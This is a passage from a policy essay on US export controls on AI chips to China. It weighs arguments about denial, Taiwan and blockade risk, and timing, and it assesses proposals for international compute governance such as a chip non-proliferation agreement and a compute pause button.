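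Critics of denial think it also weakens American influence in the long run. Chan argues that US controls slow China's AI now but may speed up its chipmaking later, as Chinese laboratories and chip designers work together in a system that excludes American technology. By his figures, Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market before 2023, and Chinese chips had nearly 41% in 2025. Anthropic replies that China's chip programme predates the controls and is still far behind.

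The models and the long-run arguments can both be right, because the US would lose leverage only later. If China overcomes its shortages of memory and chipmaking machines in the 2030s, the US will have less to offer or withhold in negotiations. A government that expects the decisive period to come before then may accept that loss.

### Less time to prepare, and the risk to Taiwan

Faster chips can bring dangerous capabilities forward for everyone. Suppose a new generation of chips lets American companies build a model with dangerous hacking skills a year earlier, and open-weight models reach the same level several months later, as they do now. Defenders still have those months, but they lose a year in which to write rules, fix software and train staff. The argument applies to Nvidia's yearly releases as much as to sales to China.

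The usual reply is that a lead lets the US slow down safely. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to improve their models more slowly, but said that the size of the American lead over China limits how much they can slow down. If a leader seven months ahead halved its pace, a rival that kept its own pace would catch up after 14 months, or after four years if the lead were two years.

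Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. American models have stayed ahead on benchmarks, but many people still feel that China is about to win because of its electricity, talent or factories. Qian thinks this anxiety could turn "get ahead first" into a permanent argument against slowing down. The criticism seems fair, because a lead helps with safety only if the leader eventually uses it to slow down. But in November, METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before.

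Where chips are made adds a military risk. TSMC makes nearly all the leading American AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. If AI decides the balance of power, a blockade that stopped TSMC's deliveries would hurt the US badly. Export controls could make a blockade more tempting to China, because it would lose less if the controls already kept it from buying the best of those chips.

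Cutting off Taiwan would not give China a lead in AI. At its estimated 2026 rate, Huawei would need about 16 years to make as much compute as five American companies owned at the end of 2025. The American chips would wear out long before then, and Huawei could expand, but a blockade would mainly stop the growth of American compute for some years. It would also disrupt China's own supply of ordinary chips and much of its trade. Beijing's decisions about Taiwan depend on many things besides AI, so chip policy probably changes the risk of war only slightly. Moving production to places such as TSMC's factories in Arizona would reduce the damage from a blockade, but it takes years.

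### How the answer depends on timing

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that chip policy depends largely on whether AI progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau for a long time. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) summarises their argument. They argued that if progress accelerates, rivals will struggle to copy the best systems quickly, so the US should tighten controls at every stage of the chip supply chain as far as it can enforce them.

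Brookings accepted that logic, but in February 2026 it wrote that progress from scaling seemed to have stalled and that the leading models were becoming interchangeable. It therefore saw little reason to give up the world's largest chip market. METR's findings contradict the premise that progress had stalled, which weakens the case for selling by Brookings' own reasoning. However, METR did not find that superintelligence was imminent, and someone who expects today's acceleration to fade could still hold Brookings' view.

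Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) relies less on the date. It argues that chips will not be a permanent chokepoint, because smugglers get around the rules, algorithms improve, and countries benefit from AI by using it widely as well as by building the best model. DeepSeek's efficient models are one of its main examples, though better algorithms also help the leader. It recommends combining chip controls with checks on who rents compute and limits on how people can query leading models.

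The experts also disagree about when controls have the most effect. Chan thinks they slow China in the near term and weaken later. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects the opposite. It argues that the deciding factor is how much compute one laboratory can gather, and that China could pool enough chips to match American clusters of 100,000 chips and later perhaps 500,000. Pooling would fail only when a leading model needs millions of chips, around 2030. If CSIS is right and the decisive period comes in 2028, the controls would have their full effect too late.

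Growth since then has made CSIS's near-term forecast look doubtful. The shortage of compute it expected in China around 2030 seems to have arrived early for training the largest models. A single Chinese laboratory would have needed 62% of all the compute ChinaTalk attributes to China to match what OpenAI was using in December 2025, and that compute is spread across many owners. CSIS counted 4.6 million chips in China and 14.3 million in the US, but many of the Chinese ones were weak H20s. Chinese laboratories may still have enough compute to find good methods with smaller experiments.

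On the evidence of late 2026, the argument for denying China AI chips is stronger than it was at the start of the year, but it still depends on three uncertain conditions. AI research has to keep accelerating, a chip shortage has to keep Chinese research from accelerating too, and American companies or their government have to do something useful with the extra time.

### Limiting chips by agreement

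Some researchers would replace rivalry over chips with international limits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would check whether each country properly regulates the training of leading models, and countries without its approval could not import advanced chips. Governments would start by giving every chip a unique number and recording its owner, then add random audits and, later, controls built into the hardware.

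Access to chips gives countries a reason to join, and there are few enough suppliers to make the threat of withholding chips credible. Belfield points out that many steps in AI chip production involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under comparable controls has six to 59 manufacturers. The plan assumes that better models will keep needing more compute. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would lose much of its purpose if algorithms became far more efficient or developers learned to train large models across many scattered sites.

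Such an agreement could divide the world into haves and have-nots. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Belfield's agreement would be fairer in principle, because any country could qualify by regulating its developers. But the countries that design and make the chips would have the most influence over the standards, and their companies already own most of the world's supply. Belfield also proposes that the US and its allies carry out the leading training runs in a joint project, which would leave other countries even further from the frontier.

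Belfield's international agency would also have to promote research and share the benefits of AI. Sharing them could answer part of the objection if poorer countries received guaranteed computing time or models they could run themselves. A promise of remote access would be worth less, since the US government showed in June 2026 that it could cut allies off from leading models without warning.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop large training runs everywhere. It would combine limits on chip production with licences, a global register of chips, and hardware that blocks runs above a set size. The paper mentions possible initial limits of 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. The first limit is much stricter.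 About 3,200 H100s could reach 10^25 operations in 90 days, while a cluster at the second limit would have around 100,000 H100s and could reach that total in three days.

The limit on training runs would also have to fall over time. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every nine months, a limit of 10^25 would have to drop to about 10^23 within five years to block the same models. That is less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, so the rule would gradually apply to universities and small companies. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the limit based on tests of what models can do.

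A limit on production alone would come too late to prevent large training runs. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could together perform about 6 × 10^28 operations in 90 days, thousands of times the proposed limit. A production limit would also preserve today's unequal distribution of chips. China would have little reason to accept that, and Huawei could keep making chips if China refused. An agreement would probably have to let countries with few chips catch up to some common level, which would mean the United States selling or giving away compute it now tries to withhold.
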